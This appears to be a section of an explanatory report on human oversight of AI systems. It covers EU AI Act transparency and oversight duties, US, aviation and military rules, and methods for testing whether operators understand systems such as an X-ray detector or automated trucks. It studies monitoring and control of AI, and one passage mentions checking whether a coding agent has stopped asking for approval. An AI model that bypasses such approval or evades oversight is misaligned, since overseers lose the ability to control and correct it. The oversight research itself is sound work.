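The word "relevant" can reasonably be read to cover only what could change an overseer's decisions. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, reads the requirement more strictly. It says in a non-binding guide that the people responsible for a system must be able to understand its capabilities and limitations "in detail".

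The guide's own example, an insulin pump that uses AI to set doses, is more selective. In it, doctors need to know, in medical terms, whether the doses are having the right effect, and patients need the kind of explanation a doctor would give at a check-up. Technicians need the same information as the doctors, but in technical terms. Technicians probably don't need all of this, since they don't decide on treatment. They would probably gain more from knowing which readings suggest a faulty sensor, because the guide's example of an accident starts with a faulty sensor.

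Article 14 doesn't mention how much time an overseer has. Someone could understand a system's limitations and know where the stop button is, but have only three seconds to realize they need it. A court might decide that such a person can't oversee the system "effectively", which the article requires, but a provider that worked through the five items would not notice the problem.

### Instructions for the deployer, competence for the overseer

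Much of what overseers learn will come from the instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these must state the system's accuracy, the known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances of use that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. They must include information about the training data only "when appropriate". The article is therefore stricter about explaining when a system may fail than about explaining how it was made, which broadly matches the common view of what drivers need to know about their cars.

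Suppose the provider of the X-ray program knew how much worse it did on patients without a chest drain, but published only its overall accuracy. That would probably break the rule, because the absence of a drain is a known circumstance that affects accuracy. If the provider had hardly tested the program on such patients, it would have no reliable figure to publish, but it would be appropriate to tell hospitals that the training images included few of them.

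The instructions must also describe any changes to the system that the provider had already planned at its first assessment. An unplanned update can change which errors the system makes, too. Since the instructions have to be correct, the provider would presumably have to revise them, but Article 13 doesn't set a deadline for telling a doctor who relies on the old pattern of errors.

The instructions go to the deployer, such as a hospital, which could receive excellent ones and never use them. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the hospital's duties. It must use the system according to the instructions, assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

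"Necessary" is as open as "appropriate", but Article 14 makes it more specific. If overseers must be able to override an output, they need the competence to recognise when an output should be overridden and the authority to override it without first persuading a manager.

Knowledge can also be lost when one company adapts another's AI system. If a recruitment firm turns another company's general-purpose system into a tool for ranking applicants, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Under a 2026 amendment, the original provider has to tell the firm about "known limitations and failure modes". The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A firm that converted the system anyway would have to find the weaknesses itself.

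### What applies in December 2026

Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to apply to systems such as hiring programs from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The law firm Cooley reports in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* that the amendments entered into force on 27 July.

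The rules now differ a good deal between operators:

| Person in charge | Main rules on what they must understand | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter who screens applicants with AI | Articles 13, 14 and 26 | From 2 December 2027 |
| Official who decides on benefits with AI | Articles 13, 14 and 26 | From 2 December 2027; for most older systems, by 2 August 2030 |
| Doctor who uses the X-ray program | Articles 13, 14 and 26, if the program is a high-risk medical device | From 2 August 2028 |
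| Worker who supervises a factory robot with an AI safety function | Machinery rules, to which the Commission must add matching requirements | By 2 August 2028 |
| Driver of an automated car | Vehicle rules, including those on takeover | Already |
| Developer who uses a coding agent | Usually only Article 4, on AI literacy | Already |
| Officer in charge of a weapon | Military rules, because the Act excludes military systems | Depends on the country |

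The doctor's legal position may still change, because the Commission can limit some of the Act's requirements where product law, such as medical device law, already protects people equally well. It has until August 2027 to specify these cases.

Outside the public sector, the Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption covers the whole type and model, so if a company sells one copy of an X-ray program before August 2028, private hospitals can keep buying the same program for years without Article 14 applying to it. The exemption has the reasonable aim of avoiding unnecessary redesigns, but it may mean that doctors who use the oldest programs are the last to get usable information about them.

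Article 4 applies, but in a weaker form than before. It used to require providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and need not guarantee "any specific level" for any individual. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that the stricter duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular.

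There are reasons to keep Article 4's AI literacy requirement light. A florist who uses a chatbot to draft advertisements doesn't need a training programme, and general AI literacy is a poor substitute for knowing a particular system's weaknesses. But for many operators in the EU, Article 4 is the only part of the AI Act in force that concerns their understanding. Someone who uses AI to screen job applicants today may legally know very little about the program, as long as their employer has taken some measures to teach them.

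Further guidance is coming. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, lists a European standard on human oversight that was still a draft in August and open for public comment until 7 October. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported in May that the Commission's draft guidelines covered which systems are high-risk, and that guidelines on the obligations themselves would follow.

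### American rules on medical software

A 2016 US law excludes software that advises health professionals from the medical devices regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if, among other conditions, the software enables them to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify for this exclusion, so the X-ray program would be a device even if clinicians could review the basis of its recommendations.

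The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, also considers how much time a doctor has to check a recommendation. A doctor choosing a long-term treatment for high blood pressure can look up the guideline behind a recommendation, but one warned that a patient is about to collapse probably can't. The FDA therefore treats software for such urgent decisions as a device, even if it shows the basis for its recommendations.

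In the American approach, the regulator's review partly replaces the user's. The FDA doesn't regulate software if clinicians can check its recommendations themselves. If they can't, the manufacturer may have to show the agency that the software works. The AI Act, by contrast, requires both that high-risk systems pass an assessment and that someone understand them.

The weak point of the American approach is its assumption that people who can review the basis of a recommendation won't rely on it too much. The experiments on apartment prices give reason to doubt this. Clinicians may also never look at the reasons available to them. The condition concerns whether the software makes review possible, which is easier for a manufacturer to show than whether people actually review the reasons.

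### Explanations for pilots and controllers

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more specific about fitting information to its user. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning separates the explanations that engineers and accident investigators need from those that pilots and air traffic controllers need. For pilots and controllers, a company seeking approval should choose how detailed an explanation is based on the task, the situation, the user's expertise and how much users generally trust the system. It should also take urgency into account when deciding when the explanation appears.

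A pilot can need different levels of detail on the same flight, even though the pilot's expertise hasn't changed. When choosing between two airports with plenty of fuel left, the pilot could use the reasons for a recommendation, such as the wind at each. After a collision warning, the pilot needs to know which way to steer, and any reasons can wait until after landing.

This guidance is not binding, and it lets the company judge what suits the task, but the company has to give reasons for its choice that a regulator can question. The AI Act mostly does not apply directly to aviation, though the Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it makes aviation rules on AI safety components.

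### Military rules

The "understanding" principle in British defence policy requires the relevant individuals to appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and requires designers to include ways to make this possible. JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive, puts this and the ministry's other AI principles into practice. The understanding needed depends on the role. A commander who decides where to use a weapon needs to know its limits in that place, while the engineer who maintains it needs to know more about its parts.

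The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, give clear feedback on the weapon's status and include clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Training must help operators understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. The Patriot crew that shot down the British jet had been trained mostly on generic threats, so a training rule like this, properly applied, might have helped them.

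The directive doesn't require a person to approve every attack, so a commander may be able to exercise an appropriate level of judgement before launch, as with Wood's anti-tank weapon. But it doesn't specify how well the commander must understand the weapon to exercise that judgement.

Drafts from the 2025 UN talks on autonomous weapons used similar language, calling for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This may be as much as countries with very different weapons can agree on. Two countries could accept this wording and still train their operators to quite different standards.

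### Can anyone audit "appropriate"?

Most of these rules let the required level of understanding depend on the context, and make whoever designs or supplies the system responsible for enabling that understanding. The main exceptions, such as the AI Act's rule on competence and the American rule on military training, put duties on the organisation that uses the system. None of the rules lists facts that every operator must know.

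The case for this flexibility is strong. Article 14 has to cover both a recruiter with days to decide and a doctor with minutes. A fixed list of required knowledge long enough for both would make each of them learn things they can't use, and the training experiments with drivers suggest that long lists of limitations have other drawbacks. Providers also update their systems far more often than legislators amend laws, so a fixed list would go out of date.

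Sterz and colleagues argue that Article 14 of the EU AI Act is too vague for anyone to tell whether a provider has complied. They examined it shortly before its final adoption, and the wording they criticised is still there. They call its five items a loose collection and say the items vary widely in how specific they are. The stop button is concrete, but the duty to enable an understanding of limitations "leaves a lot of room for interpretation". Because the Act requires each item only "as appropriate", it can be unclear how, or even whether, an item applies to a given system.

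A provider that follows technical standards gets a presumption of compliance, but a court can still decide that the resulting oversight was not effective. Sterz and colleagues fear that standards bodies, with so little guidance, will write standards that fail in court. They also point out that Article 14 never mentions a system's inputs, which can matter as much as its outputs. Other articles partly fill that gap by requiring the instructions to describe the input data when appropriate, and by requiring deployers to make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative.

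They can criticise vagueness in the law and still defend it in their own definition of effective oversight, because a definition can stay general if somebody makes it specific for each system before people use it. The AI Act comes close to requiring this, since the provider has to describe the oversight measures in the instructions, but no article clearly requires anyone to write down what a particular overseer has to know.

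More precise rules don't always help either. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) predicts that audits will range from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works. One possible checklist item is that the overseer "has been made aware of their tendency to overtrust" the system's outputs. An auditor could tick this item after finding one slide about overtrust in a training course, but the Tempe crash showed that even weeks of training don't guarantee attention.

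Article 14 of the EU AI Act has one rule that is easy to audit. When a system identifies people remotely, for example from camera footage, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can lift this rule for police, migration, border and asylum authorities. An auditor can check that the record names two people, but both could trust the system too much and confirm a wrong match within seconds.

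A sensible compromise would keep "appropriate" in the law and have the provider and deployer write down what level of understanding that means for each system and role. An auditor could then check whether that level was reasonable and whether the operators met it. Deciding what is reasonable would still take judgement, but a regulator, a patient or a court could dispute a specific claim.

### A statement for one system

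In this invented example, a hospital uses the X-ray program in its emergency department. The hospital's statement of what operators must understand could fit on a page.

| | |
|---|---|
| System | Collapsed-lung detector for chest X-rays, version 4.1 |
| Operator | The emergency doctor who decides whether to treat a patient or send them home |
| Failure to prevent | Sending home a patient whose collapsed lung the program missed |
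| Powers | The doctor can overrule any result, consult a radiologist or order another scan, without asking permission |
| Limit | Among patients with a collapsed lung and no chest drain, the doctor and the program together miss no more than 10 in 100 |
| Person who answers for its use | The head of radiology, who must also know that few training images showed untreated patients |
| Expiry | When the provider changes the program, or after 12 months |

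| What the doctor must know | What the doctor must do | Who makes this possible |
|---|---|---|
| The program misses 40% of collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, and 2% in patients with one | If there is no drain, record a finding before opening the program's result | The provider measures the rates; the hospital hides the result until the doctor has recorded a finding |
| The program uses only the X-ray | If the symptoms or injury suggest a collapsed lung, ask for a second opinion even if the program found nothing | The provider lists the inputs; a radiologist is always on call |
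| "Not analysed" doesn't mean "normal" | Treat the X-ray as one that nobody has read | The provider displays the two messages differently |
| A result can take five minutes | If the patient is getting worse quickly, don't wait for it | The provider states the longest delay |
| An update can change the error rates | Stop using the program until there is a new statement | The provider announces updates; the head of radiology issues the statement |

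The doctor does not need to know how many images the provider used for training, how the network works or what its confidence threshold is.

Most of the entries can be checked from records. The software can log whether the doctor recorded a finding before seeing the result, and the hospital can count patients who return with a collapsed lung that both the doctor and the program missed. Checking whether doctors understand the statement requires a separate test, because they could record a careless finding just to unlock the result.

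The limit of 10 in 100 comes from the doctor's own accuracy as well as the program's. If the doctor finds 85% of collapsed lungs, the program finds 60% of those without a drain, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss

0.15 × 0.40 = 6%.

This assumes that the doctor follows up whenever either the doctor or the program finds something. The limit allows for some overlapping mistakes, because an X-ray that is hard for the program may also be hard for the doctor. A real statement would also need a limit on unnecessary treatment, because following up every finding includes following up false alarms.

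The hospital has to justify its limit of 10 misses in 100, and patients might reasonably want a lower one. If the limit were 3, teaching the doctor more about the program would probably not be enough, because the program and a doctor who followed the statement perfectly would still miss about 6 in 100 together. The hospital would need a better program, a more accurate doctor or a second doctor. A second doctor who was equally accurate and made independent mistakes would reduce the misses to 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.40, or 0.9%.

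## Checking whether an operator understands enough

Before the hospital tests whether doctors understand its statement on the X-ray program, someone should check on paper whether the program displays enough information for anyone to pass, because training can't supply what the display leaves out.

### Systems as states and transitions

An analyst can describe a machine as a set of states and the transitions between them. A simplified landing gear has four states: up, lowering, locked down and raising. When the pilot moves the lever down, the gear goes from "up" to "lowering", and a few seconds later it reaches "locked down" by itself.

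The analyst can write the operator's mental model in the same form, usually with fewer states. This simplification is harmless unless it combines states that require different actions, such as "lowering" and "locked down" for a pilot about to land.

Moses and Shamo (2013) turn this into a formal test in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*. They start from a computer science definition of knowledge, in which a person knows a fact if it is true in every situation the person can't tell apart from the present one. For example, a driver whose brake-fluid warning light is off knows there is enough fluid only if the light is reliable. If the light might be broken, the driver can't tell "enough fluid" from "too little fluid and a broken light".

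Taken literally, the definition unrealistically implies that people know everything that follows from what they know. A chess player, for example, would know after the first move who was going to win. Moses and Shamo therefore add a more limited kind of knowledge, which consists of what operators read from the display, what they see in it at once (such as which of two numbers is larger), and what they can conclude from it in one round of reasoning with the rules they have learned. They allow only one round because operators often have to decide quickly.

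An operator's knowledge then has to meet two requirements:

- Soundness: whatever the operator concludes is true.
- Adequacy: the operator recognises every unacceptable state of the system.

If B stands for "the system is in a bad state" and K(B) for "the operator knows that it is", adequacy requires that B implies K(B), and soundness requires that K(B) implies B. Both are necessary. An operator who always believed something was wrong would recognise every bad state but be useless.

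### One light for the landing gear

In an example from Moses and Shamo, a pilot may land only when the wheels have locked in the down position. A designer who wants to save money reasons that one "wheels up" light is enough, because wheels are either up or down. But when that light is off, the pilot can't tell whether the wheels have locked or are still moving.

| Wheels | "Wheels up" light | May the pilot land? |
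|---|---|---|
| Up | On | No |
| Moving | Off | No |
| Locked down | Off | Yes |

Training cannot fix this, so the design has to change. Pilots taught that an unlit light means "ready to land" will be wrong whenever the wheels are still moving. If they are taught instead that it means "not ready", they will be wrong whenever the wheels have locked, and they will never land. Moses and Shamo prove that if a bad state looks exactly like a good one to the operator, no set of rules in the operator's head can be both sound and adequate.

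A pilot can use elapsed time as well as the light to judge whether the wheels have locked, but only if the wheels never jam. If they always lock within 15 seconds, a pilot who waits for 20 can conclude that they have locked. This method fails in a jam, when the pilot most needs to know the wheels' position.

With a second light that comes on only when the wheels have locked down, the rule becomes "land only if this light is on", and the pilot no longer has to infer anything from an unlit light or a clock. For this one decision, a single light would have been enough if the designer had made it indicate "locked down" instead of "wheels up".

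Moses and Shamo apply the same reasoning to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six people massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. In two of the accidents, the operator entered the treatment data and then corrected it so quickly that the machine never registered the correction. The screen showed the new values, but the machine treated the patient with the old ones.

The operator saw the same screen whether or not the machine had registered the change. Moses and Shamo show that no operator of this machine, however well trained, could have had adequate knowledge. In their model, the remedy is to add an indication that the machine has processed the edited data. Their proof assumes that this indication is correct and that the operator notices it. The machine they model is also heavily simplified, and they expect few real systems to be as easy to model.

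### The smallest model that will do

Software can calculate how far an operator's model can be simplified. It first groups the states in which the operator may do the same things. It then splits any group whose states could later develop in different ways that matter to the operator, and repeats this until no group needs splitting.

Suppose the pilot only has to decide about landing. The software starts with "locked down", where the pilot may land, and a group of the other three states, where the pilot may not. That group is too coarse, because "lowering" turns into "locked down" if the pilot waits, while "up" and "raising" never do. The software therefore splits off "lowering". It can leave "up" and "raising" together, since in both the pilot has to move the lever before waiting is any use. Three states remain out of four:

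| What the pilot has to distinguish | States of the gear | What to do in order to land |
|---|---|---|
| Not coming down | Up, raising | Move the lever down |
| Coming down | Lowering | Wait |
| Locked down | Locked down | Land |

A smaller model is good enough for operating the system if, at every point, the user knows exactly which commands the system will accept, and the system never responds in a way the model rules out. Computer scientists call this "full control".

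The display determines how much of the model the pilot can read and how much they have to infer. The lever shows whether they have set the wheels to come down. If the only light is "wheels up", they have to use the elapsed time to infer when the wheels have locked down. A "locked down" light would show this directly.

If the wheels can jam, the pilot's model needs a fourth state, "jammed". This state looks like "coming down", but waiting doesn't help. The pilot then has to learn how long lowering normally takes, or the designer has to add a jam warning. For each additional kind of failure, either the operator has to learn another fact or the designer has to display something more.

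Designers can also work out what the display has to contain. *Trust-based user-interface design for human-automation systems* (2020) gives a method for finding sets of sensor readings that are enough for the user to keep track of the situation, but would not be if any one reading were removed. There may be several such sets, and the smallest isn't necessarily the best, because it may leave the user with more to infer.

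### Why paper checks are not enough for learned systems

All these checks need a complete and correct description of the system, and usually of its user too. *HIFuzz* (2023), a paper on testing how people interact with small drones, cites a review that found formal methods useful for finding interface weaknesses. But it warns that the results are only as reliable as their assumptions, and that in a new field such as small drones, models of user behavior are unlikely to be complete or correct.

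A more basic problem with an AI system that has learned from data is that an analyst can't mark the bad states in the description, because nobody can list the X-rays on which the program will fail. Even if someone could, the doctor's knowledge would not be adequate, because the program reports that it found nothing both when the lung is healthy and when it has missed a collapse. The doctor can also look at the X-ray, but in the invented hospital example the doctor misses 15% of collapsed lungs, so some bad states will look the same as good ones to everyone involved.

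By Moses and Shamo's strict standard, operators who rely on a fallible classifier know enough only if they can detect every one of its errors by other means. That is too much to ask of a doctor who uses one. For learned systems, we have to require that operators recognise enough of the bad states rather than all of them, and we can't prove from a diagram that they do.

Paper checks are still useful for everything around the learned part. They can show whether a driver can always tell who is in control, or whether an employee can tell that a coding agent has stopped asking for approval. If the X-ray program left the screen blank both when it had found nothing and when it had not analysed the image, an analyst could find this in an afternoon without involving any patients.

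### Tests of prediction

The simplest test is to show people new cases and ask them what the system will do. Stringham and colleagues used a test of this kind, as did Li and Steyvers.

Such a test is easy to design badly. Suppose the hospital shows doctors X-rays of collapsed lungs, 80% of them with a chest drain, and asks whether the program will find each collapsed lung. The program finds 90.4% of them, so a doctor who has learned nothing and always answers "yes" will score about 90%.

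The hospital might try to fix this by using equal numbers of X-rays with and without a drain. The doctor who always answers "yes" would then score 79%. A doctor who knew the error rates perfectly would get the same score, because the program finds 60% of collapsed lungs even without a drain, so "yes" is still the better guess each time. The test wouldn't distinguish a doctor who understood the program from one who didn't.

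A better question is "Out of ten X-rays like this one, how many collapsed lungs will the program miss?" The right answer is about four if the X-ray shows no drain and about zero if it shows one. The hospital could also ask what the doctor would do next, since the statement requires doctors to record their own finding first when there is no drain.

The experiments on apartment prices showed that accurate predictions don't guarantee good decisions. A prediction test can show that an operator lacks necessary knowledge, but passing it doesn't show that the operator will use that knowledge.

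### Planted errors

To find out whether operators catch mistakes, an organisation can plant some, as Anthropic did in its study of coding agents.

The score has to include correct outputs that the operator wrongly rejects. Imagine two operators who each review 100 outputs, ten of which contain planted errors:

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors rejected | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
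| Correct outputs rejected | 9 of 90 | 45 of 90 |
| Share of rejections that were justified | 50% | 17% |

Both operators catch nine of the ten errors, but B does so largely by rejecting a lot, and an operator who rejected everything would catch all ten.

Errors are usually much more common in a test than at work, which makes people look harder for them. A more realistic test is to plant errors rarely during ordinary work, with a safeguard that stops a planted error from taking effect if the operator misses it.

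Testing an operator with planted errors produces results slowly. An operator who reviews 100 outputs a day, with one planted error in every 200, will see ten planted errors in 20 working days. Catching all ten would be encouraging, but an operator who misses a quarter of errors would still have about a 6% chance of doing so (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056).

To be reasonably confident that the miss rate is below 10%, the organisation would need about 29 catches in a row, because

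0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047.

One operator would need almost three months to encounter that many. Three operators together could do it in one month, but the result would measure the team as a whole and could hide a weak member.

Operators who know that some errors are planted may watch more closely. The extra attention is useful during real work, but it means the organisation can't assume that they would do as well without the planted errors.

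### Simulated takeovers

Some operators can answer every question correctly and still be unable to do their job. *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical accident involving a platoon, a line of trucks that drive close together and exchange data by radio. The driver of the leading truck sees roadworks ahead and expects the truck to change lanes by itself. The driver realises late that it may not, and swerves into the other lane. The truck behind can't swerve as sharply, so it signals its driver to take over 30 metres before the roadworks. At 20 metres per second, that leaves the driver 1.5 seconds, and the truck crashes.

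A written question about roadworks could have revealed the leading driver's mistake. The following driver was watching the road as required and may have understood the system perfectly well, so no written question would have revealed that driver's problem, but a simulator would have revealed it at once.

Calvert and colleagues also report a simulator experiment in which 22 professional truck drivers had to take back control while driving in a platoon. The drivers needed 2 to 3 seconds on average if they had been monitoring the system, and more than 5 seconds if they had not. After taking control, they needed at least 10 seconds to become fully engaged in driving. A test that measured only the time until a driver touched the wheel would therefore miss most of the period in which the driver was vulnerable.

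The average can also mislead. In another experiment they cite, drivers took between 2.8 and 23.8 seconds to resume control. Some of the slow drivers were probably just taking their time. But a designer who allows 10 seconds needs to know what share of drivers have the vehicle properly under control by then in an urgent, unexpected situation. The first takeover in a session is the most informative, because practice makes the later ones faster.

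### Testing again after a delay

People forget, so a test on the day of training overstates what an operator will understand later. For example, the difference between the effects of DeGuzman and Donmez's two training videos did not last until the later session.

The organisation should wait to retest operators for at least as long as they normally go without using the knowledge. A week may be enough for a doctor who sees a collapsed lung every week, but a driver who has to take over twice a year should be tested after months. The later test should use new cases, since operators may remember the answers to the old ones. It also helps to test some untrained people, because experience alone may have taught them as much as the training would.

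### Why self-ratings are a poor substitute

Asking operators how well they understand the system would reveal only the gaps they are aware of, though it would take much less work. The Therac-25 operator had the same information whether or not the machine had registered a correction. If asked before each treatment whether they understood what the machine was about to do, the operator would have had no reason to answer differently before the one that went wrong.

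Self-ratings also change for reasons unrelated to knowledge. People in the drone experiment felt less knowledgeable when they had no meaningful choice, and upbeat training made some drivers overconfident.

Low ratings are still useful. If a doctor admits to not knowing what "not analysed" means, the hospital doesn't need to test them on it. High ratings become useful when the hospital can compare them with results, for example by asking doctors how sure they are of each test answer. If a doctor is 90% sure of each of 20 answers, about 18 should be right. A doctor who gets only 12 right needs help more urgently than a colleague who also gets 12 right but was unsure throughout, because the colleague is more likely to ask for a second opinion.

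### Scoring everyone involved

Tests of operators leave open whether the system as a whole meets the tracing condition, which requires one person who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and colleagues present an "evaluation cascade", devised by Calvert and others, for judging this. Assessors score each person involved on a six-point scale, with 5 as the top score, for four aspects:

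- A: how far they exert operational control, such as steering and braking;
- B: how far a human is involved;
- C: how well they can understand and use the system;
- D: how well they understand their moral responsibility for it.

For each aspect, the assessors take the highest score that anyone achieves. The final result is the lowest of these scores from the first aspect through aspect D.

In a case study of a car that a human or the automation can drive, the scores were 5, 4, 2 and 2, so the result was 2 out of 5. It was easy to establish who was operating the car, but much harder to find anyone who thoroughly understood its effects or their own responsibility.

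Carrying the lowest score forward is sensible. The average of these scores is 3.25, which would imply that firm control of the steering can make up for not understanding the car. Taking the highest score for each aspect separately is a mistake, because those scores can come from different people. In an invented case, the best scores for the first two aspects are both 4. A driver scores 2 for understanding the system and 4 for responsibility, while a designer scores 5 and 1. The highest scores are then 5 for understanding and 4 for responsibility, although neither person has both.

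| Aspect | Driver | Designer | Highest | Carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: operational control | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B: human involvement | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| C: understanding the system | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| D: understanding responsibility | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The system gets 4 out of 5 because the cascade combines the designer's understanding of the car with the driver's sense of responsibility for it, even though neither person has both.

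The repair is to combine C and D for each person before comparing people:

driver: min(2, 4) = 2

designer: min(5, 1) = 1

The higher of these is 2, so the system gets 2 instead of 4. The repaired result can never be higher than the original, because a person's lower score can't exceed the best score for either aspect. In the published case study, the repaired result would be at most 2.

The repaired cascade already covers cases where people share what they know, so such sharing is not a reason to keep the original. If the designer explains the car's limits to the driver and the explanation works, the driver's own score for understanding goes up. If it doesn't work, the designer's knowledge doesn't help the driver on the road, even if the two of them together have everything the tracing condition asks for. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe their table as a compressed version that users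 can refine, so the change fits their intentions.

The split between driver and designer also appears in real crashes. In *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020) analysed three crashes: the 2016 collision with the white truck, the Tempe crash, and a 2018 collision in California between a Tesla and a parked police car. They argue that the drivers could be expected to know that they might be held responsible, but probably did not properly understand what they or the car could do in an emergency. The manufacturers knew their systems' limits but used disclaimers to protect themselves from blame, so nobody met both parts of the condition.

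Calvert and colleagues' judgement of the drivers is less certain than their judgement of the manufacturers, because they had little direct evidence of what the drivers knew and relied mainly on research showing that people are bad at monitoring automation. The NTSB later concluded that the operator's knowledge of the system was not a factor in the Tempe crash. This is compatible with their judgement, because Calvert and colleagues count the ability to use a system correctly as part of understanding it. The operator could have known the car's limits and still been unable to watch for them all evening.

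Assessors should therefore score what a person knows separately from what the person can do, and use the lower score for aspect C. Taking both scores from the tests described above would make the scores depend much less on the assessors' impressions. Aspect D is harder to test. It would be better to look at what people have done, such as whether the head of radiology has ever suspended a program that was performing badly, than to rely on a signed declaration of responsibility, which proves little.

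### When to test again

Experience alone changes what operators believe. Calvert regards drivers' experience as one way to improve control over an automated vehicle. Moses and Shamo point out that people may also form unproven and perhaps wrong beliefs about a system as they use it. A driver whose car has stopped for every parked lorry so far may conclude that it always will. This is a reason to retest operators from time to time, but after some events they should be tested straight away.

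A software update is the most obvious reason to check again, since it can change which cases the system gets wrong. Instead of repeating every test, the organisation can check on paper whether the update has added a state, a message or an automatic action, and run both versions on the same cases to see which results have become worse. Operators then need a test on whatever has changed for them. If nothing has, a short notice may be enough.

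Someone has to tell the operators about the change first. Boeing initially did not tell pilots about MCAS. A retest can't help if the people who arrange it don't know about the change either.

What an operator knows about a system can become insufficient when the setting changes, even if the software stays the same. If the hospital starts using the X-ray program in intensive care, many more patients will have feeding tubes, which the program might mistake for chest drains. The original test should cover smaller variations, such as roadworks that leave a stretch of motorway without the lane markings most steering systems need. A driver should know what the car will do there before using the steering system for the first time.

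A near miss can show whether an operator understands the system well enough, provided that someone reports it. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, attribute aviation's low accident rate partly to the systematic reporting of all incidents. An investigator should ask the operator what they expected the system to do before showing them what it did, because people struggle to remember their expectations once they know the outcome. If the expectation was wrong, colleagues with the same training may share the mistake and should be tested too. If it was right but the operator had no time to act on it, more training is unlikely to help, and the designer should look at the time allowed for a response or the fallback.

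A retest is easiest to overlook when an experienced operator changes roles. A driver who has spent years in the following trucks of a platoon knows the trucks, the routes and the software, but has had little practice at the leading driver's job of judging whether conditions suit the whole platoon and when to intervene for everyone behind. An operator's role can also change while they stay in the same seat. When Uber went from two operators per car to one, it had good reason to test whether one person could do the job alone.
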